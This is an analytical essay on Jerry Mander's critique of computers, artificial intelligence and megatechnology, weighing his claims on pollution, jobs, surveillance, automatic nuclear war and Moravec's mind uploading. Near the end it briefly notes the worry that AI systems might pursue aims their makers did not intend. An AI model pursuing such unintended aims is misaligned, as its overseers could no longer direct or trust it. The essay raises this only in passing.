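# Jerry Mander's critique of computers and artificial intelligence in In the Absence of the Sacred

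## The book and its claim that technology is not neutral

*In the Absence of the Sacred* is a 1991 book by Jerry Mander (1936–2023), a San Francisco advertising man who became a leading publicist of the American environmental movement. Mander argues that computers benefit corporations, governments and armies more than anyone else. He also argues that computers, robots, artificial intelligence and genetic engineering are merging into one worldwide system hostile to nature and to the peoples who still live close to it.

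Mander's critique rests on a more general claim that technology is not neutral. He rejected the belief that a machine has no politics of its own and that only its users decide its effects, and he thought this belief was very convenient for the people who profit from machines.

### An advertising man

Mander studied economics at the Wharton School and Columbia, then applied to several advertising firms and got no offers. According to Turner's *In Appreciation* (2023), he later learned that the big agencies of the time would not hire Jews. He went west, did publicity for a film festival and for an improvisational theatre group that opposed the Vietnam War, and in 1966 joined the agency of Howard Gossage, a celebrated San Francisco adman. He worked in advertising for fifteen years, including five as partner and president of Freeman, Mander & Gossage, according to Mesa Refuge's *Jerry Mander*.

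The campaign that made his name began the same year. The US government wanted to build two dams inside the Grand Canyon, and David Brower, who ran the Sierra Club, a conservation society, brought the agency a draft advertisement opposing them. Gossage and Mander thought the draft was terrible and wrote their own. They and Brower couldn't agree on which to use, so they persuaded *The New York Times* to print his in half the copies of its 9 June 1966 issue and theirs in the other half. Brower's had one coupon to cut out and post, while theirs had seven, addressed to the Interior Secretary, members of Congress and others. Theirs won, by three to two as Brower remembered it and by about three to one as Mander did. The next day a tax agent delivered a letter putting the club's tax-deductible status under review. Large donations fell, but the story brought the club sympathy. Its membership doubled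 to nearly 80,000 in two years, and the government never built the dams.

In the most famous advertisement of the series, Mander asked whether we should also flood the Sistine Chapel so that tourists could get nearer the ceiling. The dam-builders had said that small boats on the new lakes would let visitors touch the canyon's walls, according to The Nation's *Jerry Mander Was the Groundbreaking Activism-Adman*. Mander set the loss beside the benefit that the promoters advertised, and he later recommended doing much the same for every new machine.

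By then he was writing advertisements for audio equipment and Land Rovers as well as for wilderness, and the combination bothered him. The agency dissolved in the early 1970s, and he spent the rest of his advertising career at nonprofit agencies with clients such as environmental groups and Planned Parenthood. In 1978 he published *Four Arguments for the Elimination of Television*. Catherine Ingram, who interviewed him for The Sun, summarizes its thesis as the claim that nobody could reform television, no matter who controlled it. The book was thus already arguing that one technology was not neutral. His widow, Koohan Paik-Mander, traces this argument to Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist who taught that the medium is the message. In her obituary of him, *Jerry Mander* (Resilience, 2023), she adds that he often called the 1991 book a continuation of the one on television.

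### Two books made into one

Mander had planned to write two books, as he explains in the introduction to *In the Absence of the Sacred*, which the journal *The Trumpeter* printed as an excerpt in 1993. One was a critique of technological society that would extend his critique of television to computers, robots, space travel, artificial intelligence, genetics and satellites. The other would update Dee Brown's *Bury My Heart at Wounded Knee*. Mander admired Brown's history of the American wars against the Indians, but he thought it left readers with the impression that the Indians were all gone and nothing remained to be done. Over one and a half million Indians were living in the United States when he wrote, and he cites a count of at least 3,000 native nations worldwide.

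Mander merged the two because he came to think that neither subject made sense without the other. In his account, a technological economy has to keep growing, so it needs oil, coal, uranium, fish and land, and much of what is left lies where native peoples live, in places like the Canadian Arctic, Borneo and the Amazon. He says the rest of us can take it with a clear conscience because we believe our own society is the highest stage of evolution, a belief he found on the Right and the Left, among capitalists and Marxists alike. He also uses native peoples as evidence that people can look at the same machines and judge them differently. Publishers Weekly's *Sch-In Absence/Sacred* cites his observation that the only consistent opposition to technology comes from peoples who live on the land.

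The join between the book's two subjects, technology and native societies, is still visible in the table of contents of Mander (1991), *In the Absence of the Sacred*. The three chapters of Part One are about how Americans learned to trust technology and how they might learn to distrust it. Part Two is called "The Inevitable Direction of Megatechnology", Mander's word for separate technologies and corporations joined into one worldwide system. It opens with computers in chapter 4, then covers television, corporations, space colonies and genetics. Chapter 7, on corporations, treats the corporation as itself a kind of machine. Parts Three and Four, more than half the book, are about native societies and the campaigns against them.

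Part Two covers artificial intelligence in chapter 10, which has the same title as the book and also discusses molecular engineering, megatechnology and the "postbiological age". That last phrase comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who used it for a future in which intelligent machines have replaced human beings. Mander had permission to reprint passages from Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988).

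### The essay behind the computer chapter

Mander published an early version of the chapter on computers as an essay, "Six Grave Doubts About Computers", in the December 1984/January 1985 issue of *Whole Earth Review*. It was the magazine's first issue under that name, and a $1.3 million contract for a software catalogue had just saved its publisher from failure. The editor, Stewart Brand, still filled the issue with criticism of computers, which he called biting the hand that feeds. Art Kleiner, who wrote the essay's headnote, admits that the staff mocked Mander for retyping his draft by hand in their office. The next day their computer went down, and they lost a morning's typesetting of the article. Kleiner also says that Mander would refine and expand the material in a forthcoming Sierra Club book on technological society and indigenous peoples.

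That book came out seven years later, and its fourth chapter is "Seven Negative Points About Computers". The chapter covers all six of the essay's subjects: pollution, the loss of information that machines cannot handle, jobs, war, acceleration and the politics of the machine. It discusses the last of these as centralization, the movement of power and decisions towards a few large institutions. Mander added surveillance, moved war from the middle of the list to the end and labelled it the worst-case scenario.

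The wording also changed between the essay and the book. In the essay, Mander wrote of political "tendencies" in machines. The essay's last section opens with a story about a congress of bioregionalists, people who want to break up central political power and live by local, nature-based economies. Some of them hoped to use computers to link their regions. Mary Wildwood's review of the book for the anarchist paper *Fifth Estate*, *4th World War Against Native Peoples*, quotes the new version of this story, in which Mander faults the activists for ignoring features of computers "that will inevitably result in centralization". His main argument supports the claim of a tendency much better than the claim of inevitability.

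### The reactor and the solar panel

Mander says in the introduction that he had attended dozens of conferences on the future of technology, and that at every one somebody declared, as if it were an original thought, that machines don't cause problems, people do. He says the Left agreed with the corporations that what matters is who controls the machine.

He answers by comparing two ways of making electricity. Paik-Mander and a blogger's 2010 summary, *Jerry Mander, In the Absence of the Sacred (1991)*, both report the comparison from the book, but its steps are easiest to follow in the 1984 essay.

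Mander argues that political tendencies are built into both nuclear and solar power, and that we would find them in every other technology if we looked. A nuclear power station is so expensive, complicated and dangerous that only a huge institution can undertake one. It also leaves waste that Mander says will need attention for 250,000 years, so the people who build it make decisions for societies that do not exist yet. By contrast, a few people can manage solar power on a very small scale. Mander grants that large centralized solar plants are possible, but he considered them relatively difficult and thought the technology more efficient when small. In both cases, cost, danger and scale determine who can run the technology, whatever their ideology. The economist Leopold Kohr had called nuclear energy an appropriate technology for a society that wants centralized solutions, and Mander adds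 that solar energy is appropriate for one that wants decentralized solutions.

This seems right for the reactor. Whether a private company, a socialist state or a city council owns it, it will need guards, engineers, a great deal of capital and somewhere to put the waste. The view that only the user matters doesn't explain why no user can run a reactor without a large organization.

Solar power supports the argument less firmly. Mander's concession means that solar panels allow small owners without requiring them, and large owners have since appeared. A 2023 OpEdNews article printed a later list of his attitudes towards technology and recommended them to any municipality deciding on, among other things, a large-scale solar facility. Such a facility uses a decentralized technology in a centralized way. The comparison therefore shows that some machines suit some institutions better than others,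 which is enough to refute the simple claim that technology is neutral, but it does not show that other uses are impossible.

The gap matters because Mander extends the argument to machines that are not much like reactors. In the introduction he starts with television and then turns to computers. He argues that activists in the 1960s competed for twenty seconds on the network news when they should have seen that a medium so expensive, so far-reaching and so good at making people alike would end up in the hands of corporations, the government and the military. He says the same happened with computers, and that who would benefit most from them was settled when they were invented. But anyone can own a computer, as he admits in the essay, and a writer or a small campaign can get real use out of one. Since cost and danger do not keep small users out, he has to switch tests from who can run the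 machine to who gains most from it, and he needs a separate argument for that switch.

### How a machine gets accepted

Mander, who had spent fifteen years selling things, argues that although machines have politics, hardly anyone objects when they arrive because the first news about any invention comes from those who stand to gain from it. These are corporations and their allies in government and science, and none of them has a reason to report the drawbacks. As a small boy he saw the New York World's Fair, with its dioramas of clean cities where robots did the work and people flew about with rockets on their backs. In the essay he calls those visions advertising. He estimated that the microcomputer industry alone had spent more than $700 million on advertisements in the previous year, over half of it on television.

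In the book's second chapter, Mander describes what he calls the pro-technology paradigm, which adds to the influence of advertising. According to the 2010 summary, it includes the best-case stories, the belief in neutrality, the appeal of a shiny machine that does what it promises, the tendency not to notice technology because it is everywhere, and the habit of judging a tool by what it does for oneself. While he was working on the essay, for example, friends kept asking him how computers could be a problem when they were so useful to writers.

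In a passage of the book that Talbott (1995) quotes in *On Being Responsible for Earth*, Mander argues that people notice a technology's harms only once it is well installed. By then it has become entangled with other technologies, and together they have produced another generation of machines, so removing any one of them is next to impossible. The car is his standard example. He told Ingram that you may decide cars are a mistake, but you can hardly function without one.

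Ingram asked who could have foreseen the car's effects. Mander replied that the developers generally know. He cited a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of what people had said about technologies at the time of their invention, and concluded that inventors and sellers work out most of the effects in advance, then advertise the good ones and play down the bad. This is plausible for smog or traffic deaths, but Ingram's question covered more than that, since Mander had just told her that the Gulf War resulted from the choice of the car a hundred years earlier. A carmaker in the 1890s could have known that engines burn fuel, but could not have foreseen a war over Kuwait.

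Mander found one exception to his rule. The public first heard of nuclear power when it killed, by his figure, eighty thousand people at Hiroshima. People had therefore seen the worst case before the industry began promising clean and unlimited energy, and they were already frightened. Ingram thought the debate that followed had severely weakened the industry, though both of them saw it recovering. If so, the order in which people hear about a technology affects what they will accept. It also suggests that a society can resist even a large and well-financed technology, provided the bad news comes early enough.

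### Judging by the worst

In the essay, Mander argues that we must always consider the worst possible use of a technology, because the people selling it have already told us about the best, and that only then is our judgement informed. He makes this point when discussing nuclear war, an obvious worst use of computers. In the book he gave the idea a chapter, "The Importance of the Negative View", which ends with ten recommended attitudes. Overgrown Path's *Assume all technology guilty until proven innocent* (2018) reprints them and uses the second as its title. Mander also recommends distrusting every claim that comes from a technology's proponents, separating tools that an individual or a small community can control from those that operate beyond any community's control, and never accepting that the genie cannot go back in the bottle. His tenth recommendation is to emphasize the negative,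 since this "brings balance".

Balance is a good reason for only a mild version of the rule. If advertisers present only a technology's benefits, it makes sense for critics to stress its harms, because a public that had heard both would judge better than one that had heard only the advertisements. It does not follow that the worst case should decide the matter. Any useful technology will fail a test that considers only the worst thing someone could do with it and ignores how likely that is. Even matches would fail, since someone could burn down a city with them. Mander seems to have felt this, because in the essay he does not rely on the mere possibility of a computer-run holocaust. He adds that military planners have already prepared for it, and that it is at least as likely an outcome of the computer age as pure democracy. That is a claim about probability, and it needs evidence about how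 military computers work.

The questions Mander wants asked of every machine are more useful than the rule. In the introduction, he first asks who gains and who loses. He then asks how the machine affects health, the mind and our dealings with nature, how it interlocks with the machines we already have, what it newly makes possible, and what we lose by it. He ends by asking where it is all going and whether we want that. In the essay, he also asks how computers affect concentrations of wealth and power, the diversity of cultures, who gets to work, and what we are capable of knowing. None of these questions assumes that the answer will be bad, and a firm believer in neutrality could put most of them to a manufacturer. But Mander also wanted society to be able to act on the answers. He told The Sun that a society should hold the debate before it commits itself and should have the political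 ability to say no, and that his own society had no mechanism even for hearing the downside.

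## Mander's seven points against computers

Mander thought nobody in the computer business had any reason to report the bad news about computers, so he set out to do it himself. His seven points, in the book's fourth chapter, begin with pollution and health and end with automatic war. According to Wildwood, he answers each of the industry's promises with testimony from people in and around it. He had already collected a good deal of such testimony for the 1984 essay. Some of it has held up well, but some was out of date by the time the book appeared.

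### Pollution and health

A colleague of Mander's remarked that people seemed to think computers were immaculately conceived. The machines were quiet and sat in clean offices, while the pollution stayed at the factory. Mander says that Silicon Valley's plants used more than two million gallons of acids and half a million gallons of solvents in a single year, and that some of this ended up in leaky dumps. Trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent, was found in several communities' drinking water. Some companies gave out truckloads of free bottled water without admitting anything. Workers who made the chips complained of asthma, hair loss and miscarriages, and a specialist in occupational medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, put the industry's rate of occupational illness at more than three times the manufacturing average.

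Mander also passed on reports of miscarriages and birth defects among women who worked at computer screens. This fear dated from 1980, when a cluster of birth defects appeared among screen users at the *Toronto Star* newspaper. Schnorr, Grajewski and colleagues (1991), in *Investigation of Spontaneous Abortion Among Video Display Terminal Users*, tested it by comparing two groups of telephone operators in the American southeast. One group looked up numbers on cathode-ray screens all day, while the other did very similar work with small glowing displays that gave off none of the suspected very low frequency radiation. The researchers took the women's hours from payroll records, so their estimates of screen time didn't rely on the women's memories.

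*Video display terminals and the risk of spontaneous abortion* (1991), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* months before Mander's book, reports that among 882 pregnancies, the odds of miscarriage for screen users were 0.93 times those for the other operators, with a margin of error from 0.63 to 1.38. Women who spent more than 25 hours a week at a screen were no more likely to miscarry than the rest. According to Reason's *VDT News* (1991), 14.8 percent of the screen users reported miscarriages, compared with 15.9 percent of the others. According to Wildwood, the computer chapter nonetheless includes "radiation diseases" among the harms it describes.

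The study could not test whether stress causes miscarriages, because both groups had equally stressful jobs. A later review, *Effect of electromagnetic field on abortion*, describes a study that found no extra risk among screen users as a whole, but about three times the odds of miscarriage among women whose terminals had the strongest magnetic fields as among those whose terminals had the weakest. The ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on health at work, raises the possibility that a small proportion of terminals caused the harm. So a few models may have been dangerous, but the general charge against screens fails.

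Mander's claim about the factories has better support. *Semiconductor Work and the Risk of Spontaneous Abortion* (Kim, Sung and colleagues, 2019) pooled six studies of women who worked in the industry between 1980 and 1993. Those who fabricated chips were 1.29 times as likely to miscarry as those who did not. The evidence is somewhat uneven, because the four studies that followed groups of workers showed the increase when pooled, but the two that started from miscarriages and looked backwards did not.

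Mander adds that the companies responded to complaints by moving production to Korea and Southeast Asia, where workers knew less about the danger. *Reproductive Hazards Still Persist in the Microelectronics Industry* (Kim, Kim and Lim, 2015) found a higher risk of miscarriage in Korean insurance claims from 2008 to 2012. A 2017 Korean study of 2,242 women at two plants, *The relationship between spontaneous abortion and female workers in the semiconductor industry*, found no significant increase overall, though workers who packaged chips had higher odds of miscarriage in pregnancies before 2008. The risk to these workers was probably real when Mander wrote, and it may have fallen since.

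### Employment

Industry had promised at the World's Fair that automation would end toil. Mander replies that it could do so only if everyone shared the proceeds, which would require a revolution. Instead, the proceeds went to the machines' owners, who could now do the work without people who wanted higher wages, safe working conditions and a health plan.

His best evidence came from two Stanford researchers, Henry Levin and Russell Rumberger. The US Labor Department had projected that jobs for programmers would grow by between 74 and 148 percent during the 1980s, while jobs in general grew by 22 percent. Levin and Rumberger pointed out that this growth would add relatively few jobs, because there were few programmers to begin with. The department expected about 150,000 new programming jobs and 1.3 million new jobs for janitors, nurse's aides and orderlies, nearly nine times as many.

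This is a good answer to an advertisement about the careers of the future. But Mander also says that computers eliminate many jobs and put people out of work, and the projection does not support that. A 22 percent rise in total employment means more jobs, even if many of them are bad. Levin and Rumberger were arguing about the quality of jobs. They expected computers to simplify skilled work so that employers could hire less skilled people to do it. Diana Roose, of the National Association of Working Women, told Mander that this was already happening to secretaries, who now had production quotas and little variety in their work.

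Recent evidence on AI also gives more support to worries about young people finding a first job than to worries about mass unemployment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics (November 2026), in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else must explain at least part of the drop.

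None of this settles Mander's claim about owners, who could take nearly all the gains from a machine even in a year when nobody lost a job. Testing that claim would require looking at wages and profits.

### Quantification

Mander's third point is that computers change what people count as knowledge. Computers handle numbers well but handle moods, meanings and sensations badly, so he thinks people who rely on them come to treat the numbers as the real information and everything else as inessential.

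At a conference of northern native peoples, Mander heard that the Canadian government was giving the Inuit computers and training so that they could track wildlife and use the printouts in arguments with the oil companies. He expected the printouts to change the Inuit more than the companies. He thought the Inuit would have to talk about "sustainable yield" and "animal units", and would lose the mythical and spiritual relationships with animals that had sustained them for thousands of years. He believed they would eventually think about animals just as the companies did.

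He found the same change among US forest workers described in a magazine article by R. H. Ring. The Forest Service had divided its land into management units and given each species a mathematical formula. Flathead National Forest in Montana had a planned "output" of 200 grizzly bears. The Service treated old trees as accumulated capital and valued a day's hiking among the aspens of a Colorado forest at nine dollars. Mander adds that foresters who could not stand this left, and that people who suited the machines replaced them. If he is right, the change would be hard to reverse, because no one still working there would remember what the formulas left out.

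He had a similar worry about schools. He accepted that a computer could drill children in mathematics or teach them to read, but he expected programs to crowd out the interaction between teacher and pupil. He cited the psychologist Roy Pea, who tested children who had learned the programming language LOGO and found that they could produce results without understanding them.

The strongest example for the third point appears elsewhere in the book, and Wildwood retells it. Canadian wildlife managers set a standard number and size of caribou for hunters to kill in each herd. Inuit hunters objected that the big old animals, which the managers had declared open game, kept the herd calm and knew how to survive. The managers went ahead, and the caribou population fell sharply. The knowledge they left out was practical as well as spiritual, and they managed the herds worse without it.

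But Wildwood's account of the caribou does not mention a computer. Foresters were calculating sustainable yields long before computers existed, and Talbott objects that we had the habit of reducing qualities to quantities before we built it into a machine. The computer surely makes the habit easier and more widespread. It is less clear that the Inuit would have been better off without the printouts, since an oil company was coming either way and would have had its own.

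### Surveillance

Wildwood reports that Mander saw in computers a new network for surveillance and centralized control. In the introduction, Mander writes that computers help "institutions of surveillance and control," among others, far more than they will ever help you and me. Kirkus Reviews (1991) summarizes him as saying that computers serve the military and a "Big Brother mentality" much better than they serve individuals. Mander later chaired a conference panel whose abstract, *The Case Against Computers* (Mander, Sclove and Roszak, 1995), complains that governments and other bureaucracies increasingly see privacy as a threat.

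In the 1980s, computers monitored telephone operators in 50 offices more closely than any supervisor could have. Schnorr and colleagues, explaining why the two groups in their study of these operators were comparable, mention that a computer counted and timed each woman's calls and delivered the next one within about a second.

Governments can now do something like this with what people write. Axios (2025), in *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students who appear "pro-Hamas"*, reported that the US State Department was starting to use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. Reading all their existing posts would once have taken an enormous staff. The students had computers too, but the posts they wrote on them gave the department material to search, which fits Mander's view of who gains most.

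### Acceleration

Mander begins his fifth point by observing that an institution can grow only as far as its parts can keep in touch, so faster communication makes larger institutions possible. In the essay he complains that people who believe small is beautiful have failed to notice that speed is a dimension of scale.

Mander then applies the idea to nerves, using video games as his example. Symbols on the screen pass through the player's eyes and nervous system and set off the "fight or flight" reaction, which comes out through the hands. A good player makes the program run faster, which makes the player react faster, and thinking would only slow things down. Mander asks why anyone would want quicker hands, except to keep up with the next machine. Ronald Reagan gave another reason when he publicly praised video games as training for bomber pilots. Mander later told The Sun that he had heard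 virtual reality was being used for the same purpose.

Mander expected children to become bored with nature as a result, since it barely seems to move after an afternoon of television and games. That is plausible enough, but his biology is shaky. He says that human hands and eyes adapted to natural speeds over 400,000 generations. At twenty years a generation, that is eight million years, much longer than humans have existed. He also says the player and the game evolve together, but he is describing practice, since a child who gets good at a game does not pass the reflexes on to the next generation. His evidence of harm is an Australian report on television and hyperactive children, which he extends to video games largely by analogy.

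A friend who read Mander's draft suggested a better example. Companies were using computers with satellites and infrared photography to find resources in the ground and the ocean, so they could extract them sooner. This example connects faster computers to faster mining without relying on a theory about the nervous system.

### Centralization

In the essay, Mander illustrates the sixth point by comparing two grocers. A medium-sized food market can use a computer for its stock, accounts, payroll and taxes. A supermarket chain can do all of that and also compare prices between regions, coordinate its shipping, analyse its markets and measure how fast each item sells. The chain has more parts to coordinate, so it gets more out of each computer. Mander says it would be "fair to guess" that a chain like Safeway gains at least twice as much as the smaller shop, but he offers no measurement to support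 this.

The argument does not depend on the number. The small shop and the chain compete for the same customers. If a computer saves the small shop a little and the chain a lot, the chain can cut its prices further, and the small shop may close even though its computer worked perfectly. The owner would be right both to call the machine useful and to wish that nobody had invented it. But chains were driving out corner grocers decades before either had a computer, so one would need to know how much computers contributed. Talbott thinks Mander is probably wrong about the advantage to large companies.

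Mander expected the same thing to happen on a larger scale. International banks could not have operated as they did without computers, because they needed to follow millions of pieces of information at once. In a later interview, *Transforming Public Values and Behavior* (Mander and Mendizza, 1997), he denied that four or five people had planned to take control of the world. He thought it was worse that central control follows without a plot once somebody can move vast sums anywhere by touching a key.

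This was why he so harshly criticized the bioregionalists who hoped to link their regions by computer. Some of the 250 people at their congress in Kansas City imagined turning the big institutions' invention against its makers. Mander replied that while they used their network to discuss what a company was doing in a nearby forest, the company would be moving information among thousands of its parts all over the world, and that it would also get the next, better computer first.

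The comparison works less well for activists than for grocers. A shop has to match its rival's prices every week. A group trying to save a forest may only need to learn about a logging plan in time and get enough people to a hearing, and better computers may not help the logging company much against that. Mander would have to show that the company's extra power affects the particular fight. His reply is much stronger when applied to the bioregionalists' larger aim of shrinking such companies.

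### Automatic war

Mander says people could destroy the world before they had computers, but it was difficult. Crews had to load bombers and fly them slowly over long distances, which left several hours for somebody to call off the attack. Computers and rockets eliminated those hours. They also gave each side a reason to fire all its weapons at once, because the other side could react so quickly.

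Mander put the time left at six minutes. In that time, officers would have to check the computer's warning, find the president and explain the situation, and the president would have to decide whether to fire back. Mander doubted that anyone could call this a decision. The response would have to be planned in advance, and the human part in it would be "effectively meaningless". The next step was launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles when sensors and computers report an attack, before any warhead lands. The Soviets had threatened to adopt it in Europe in response to new American missiles there. American officials called this a bluff, but Mander thought it enough that both sides had the technical means. In his view, war would then be fought between Soviet and American computer programs.

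Six minutes was the low end for warning time. A missile fired from a silo in one country took about half an hour to reach the other, though missiles in Europe or on submarines near the coast could arrive much sooner. Much of the lost time was also due to the speed of rockets. Warning computers allowed more time to respond to them, since without the computers a government might learn of an attack only when the first warhead exploded. Mander could fairly answer that long-range missiles need computers to find their targets, but that makes the computer one cause among several.

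A real case occurred the year before the essay, on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning computer reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. The Soviet authorities kept the incident secret, and the public heard of it only in the 1990s, so Mander could not have used it.

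Petrov's case supports Mander's fear of computer error, since the computer made the kind of mistake he described when he wrote that American systems had mistaken flights of birds for missiles. An automatic system acting on the false alarm alone would have fired. But the case also counts against Mander's description of the human role as meaningless. Even with only minutes to think, Petrov could overrule the computer because he knew something about how wars start and had a second instrument to check. The danger is greatest where nobody has such knowledge or a second instrument, and that depends partly on how governments set up their warning systems.

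In November 2026 the American and Chinese governments discussed AI at a summit in Shenzhen. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks mentioned the agreement. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as quoted by Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). President Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Mander would have asked how much time humans would have to make the military decisions.

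## Artificial intelligence and megatechnology, in Mander and in later critics

Mander feared that computers would leave people no real part in the decision to fight a nuclear war. In chapter ten he discusses the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected machines to replace people in everything and looked forward to it. Moravec helped found a very large robotics programme at Carnegie Mellon University. His book *Mind Children* (1988) proposed a way for people to join the machines.

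### Moving a mind into a machine

In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) treats evolution as a way of collecting information. Genes collect it slowly, by blind trial and error. Brains that can learn are faster, and culture is faster still. Moravec thought that once people could build machines with minds as good as their own, culture would no longer need DNA, and those machines would design even cleverer ones.

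Moravec used the retina to estimate when this would happen. Each of the million fibres leaving the retina sends a signal about its patch of the image roughly ten times a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions to compute each signal. That makes a billion instructions a second, about as many as the fastest commercial supercomputer of the time could manage. The brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but takes up 100,000 times the space, so Moravec multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise and got ten trillion instructions a second. Computing had been getting a thousand times cheaper every twenty years. At that rate, a supercomputer would match the brain by about 2010 and a personal computer by about 2030.

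The compromise is not much better than a guess, but the forecast of computing power was good. Graphics cards for home computers passed ten trillion calculations a second in about 2016. Moravec did worse on the order of events. He expected the fastest progress on the hardest problems to come from robots that see and move, and he expected general-purpose robots in factories by about 2000. Programs learned to write essays and prove theorems before any robot could reliably do housework.

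Moravec did not want to spend a long life listening to superior machines explain their discoveries in baby talk, so he proposed an operation. The patient stays awake while a robot surgeon opens the skull, scans the top layer of the brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient can press a button to switch that layer's work over to the program and check whether anything feels different. If nothing does, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the layer and goes on to the next. Once the skull is empty, the old body dies and the patient wakes in a new one. As a program, the mind can think a thousand times faster, travel between planets by laser, keep spare copies of itself and swap memories with other minds.

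The button is a clever answer to anyone who suspects that the patient dies, but it tests only whether the program sends the same signals as the tissue did. If the signals match, the patient will report that nothing has changed, whether or not that is true.

Mander's objection in the introduction does not depend on whether the operation would work. He writes that the advocates of a postbiological age "don't even pretend to care about the natural world" and think it silly and out of date. This isn't quite fair to Moravec, who also wanted to copy the minds of dolphins, elephants and whales, and to record the information in simpler creatures, down to their DNA. He thought this knowledge would be safer in data banks spread through the universe than in living things, which die out when conditions change. So he did care about the information in living things, though he saw no great need to keep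 the animals themselves.

Mander had already argued that people who rely on computers come to treat the measurable part of a thing as the whole, and Moravec proposed to do this to all life on earth by storing it in a data bank, where a whale would have no sea. The two men could not have used evidence to settle whether that loss matters, because Moravec valued minds and knowledge wherever they were stored, while Mander valued particular creatures and peoples living in particular places.

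To explain such plans, Mander told The Sun about Gary Coates, a Kansas State University professor who believed that people planning space colonies and redesigned genes were already lost in space, with no sense of which way was up, and were trying to get back to Eden. This explanation is hard to test, and even if true, it would not show that Moravec was wrong.

### Megatechnology and the megamachine

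Moravec expected biotechnology, robotics and ordinary engineering to merge into "a seamless array of techniques". On this point Mander agreed with him, though he thought a merger of this kind was already under way. He called the result megatechnology and, as quoted by Wildwood, defined it as the "single technological economic web enclosing the planet". The book's description at the bookseller Schweitzer Online lists computers, telecommunications, space exploration, genetic engineering, robotics and "the corporation itself" among the parts of megatechnology. In an interview (London 2001, in *Megatechnology*), Mander complained that people talk about the computer as if it were a single technology, when it is bound up with many others.

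A global company, for example, needs computer networks to coordinate its thousands of operations. The networks need satellites, which need rockets. Satellites also carry the television programmes that sell the company's goods, and they help the company find the oil and minerals to make more. Mander told The Sun that he wanted no television at all, but he called television the nervous system of the technological machine and admitted that nobody could just remove it and keep everything else in place.

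Mander's position is very hard to act on, because if no part of megatechnology can be removed alone, people must get rid of everything or nothing. But the parts do not depend on one another equally. If genetic engineering vanished tomorrow, satellites would still fly and banks would still open. Mander's argument works best for the computer, because almost everything else has come to need it.

Mander also contradicted himself about whether anyone could stop the process. In a passage from chapter ten quoted by Talbott, he writes that technological evolution "leads inevitably to its own next stages", which people can alter only slightly. But in *Economic Globalization*, a 1999 lecture given shortly before the World Trade Organization met in Seattle, he attacked much the same idea, criticizing free-traders who said that new technology had made a global economy inevitable. He replied that the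 global economy began at the Bretton Woods conference in July 1944, and that people had written its rules and could change them. He added that a thing becomes inevitable when everyone accepts that it is. The lecture makes the stronger argument, because if megatechnology depends on laws and treaties as well as machines, people can intervene in more places than chapter ten allows.

Megatechnology resembles the historian Lewis Mumford's "megamachine", a society organised as one machine with people as its parts. Wildwood names Mumford among the critics whose ideas Mander brought to a wider public. Mander uses "megatechnology" instead of Mumford's word in his chapter headings, in the definition Wildwood quotes and in his interviews. Watson (1997) prefers Mumford's word in *Against the Megamachine*, and quotes an old saying that whoever works like a machine grows a heart like one. Mander similarly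 told London that people have to become a little like machines to use them.

Mumford's megamachine, unlike Mander's megatechnology, can be made up mostly of people. His early example was the workforce that built the Egyptian pyramids, which had thousands of disciplined workers and hardly any machinery. If Mumford was right, rulers were centralizing power thousands of years before the computer, and getting rid of computers would not stop them. A megamachine is also vulnerable because the people in it can go on strike.

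### The corporation as a machine

Mander wanted readers to think of the corporation as a machine. Rachel's Environment & Health Weekly's *Corporate Behavior* (1995) quotes chapter seven, where he calls it an "autonomous technical structure", less subject to human control than most people believe. The first two of his eleven rules for how corporations behave are that they must make a profit and must grow. Others follow from what a corporation is. It has no morals because it is not human, it measures a forest in "board feet" because it needs numbers, and it can leave a town whose workers or laws become inconvenient because it has no body to tie it there.

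His main examples are two disasters. In 1984 a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed 2,000 people and injured 200,000, according to figures Mander gave *The Sun*. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil along the coast of Alaska. Mander says that the heads of both companies were horrified at first and said so publicly, and that Union Carbide's chairman promised to spend the rest of his life making amends. Both later denied responsibility and prepared to fight the lawsuits, and Union Carbide's chairman said he had "overreacted". Mander thinks they first spoke as human beings and then remembered that they were parts of a machine with different purposes.

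Mander attributes the change to shareholders' power to sue managers who put anything ahead of profit. This overstates the law, since American courts let directors spend a good deal on other things if they can say it benefits the company in the long run. It also doesn't fit one of his own examples. In a reprint of the rules, *Eleven Inherent Rules of Corporate Behavior*, Mander (2008) says that private companies such as the engineering firm Bechtel have no such duty to expand, yet behave in the same way. Bechtel has no outside shareholders, so competition or ambition must explain its behavior.

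Mander also writes that Exxon stopped cleaning the Alaskan shore once it saw that the work was not calming the public. Exxon's crews did leave in September 1989, but they returned the next spring under pressure from federal and state officials, and the company said it spent about $2 billion. Their return under pressure fits his view that corporations do not act from remorse. It also suggests that a government can get decent behaviour from a company by making the alternative expensive.

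### Aims that nobody intended

Mander said that corporations override the people running them. This sounds like AI researchers' current worry that an AI system might pursue aims its makers did not intend. But he never describes a computer acquiring an aim of its own in the 1984 essay, the introduction to the book, his interviews or the passages that reviewers quote. Even the corporation he describes pursues the profit that its founders wanted, though its managers lose the power to put something else first.

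Mander mostly feared that computers would do what armies and banks wanted, and do it very well, rather than pursue goals of their own. The false missile warnings he described were mistakes, which a machine can make without having a goal. If Moravec's robot successors replaced humanity, they would be carrying out Moravec's plan.

### Small groups and empires

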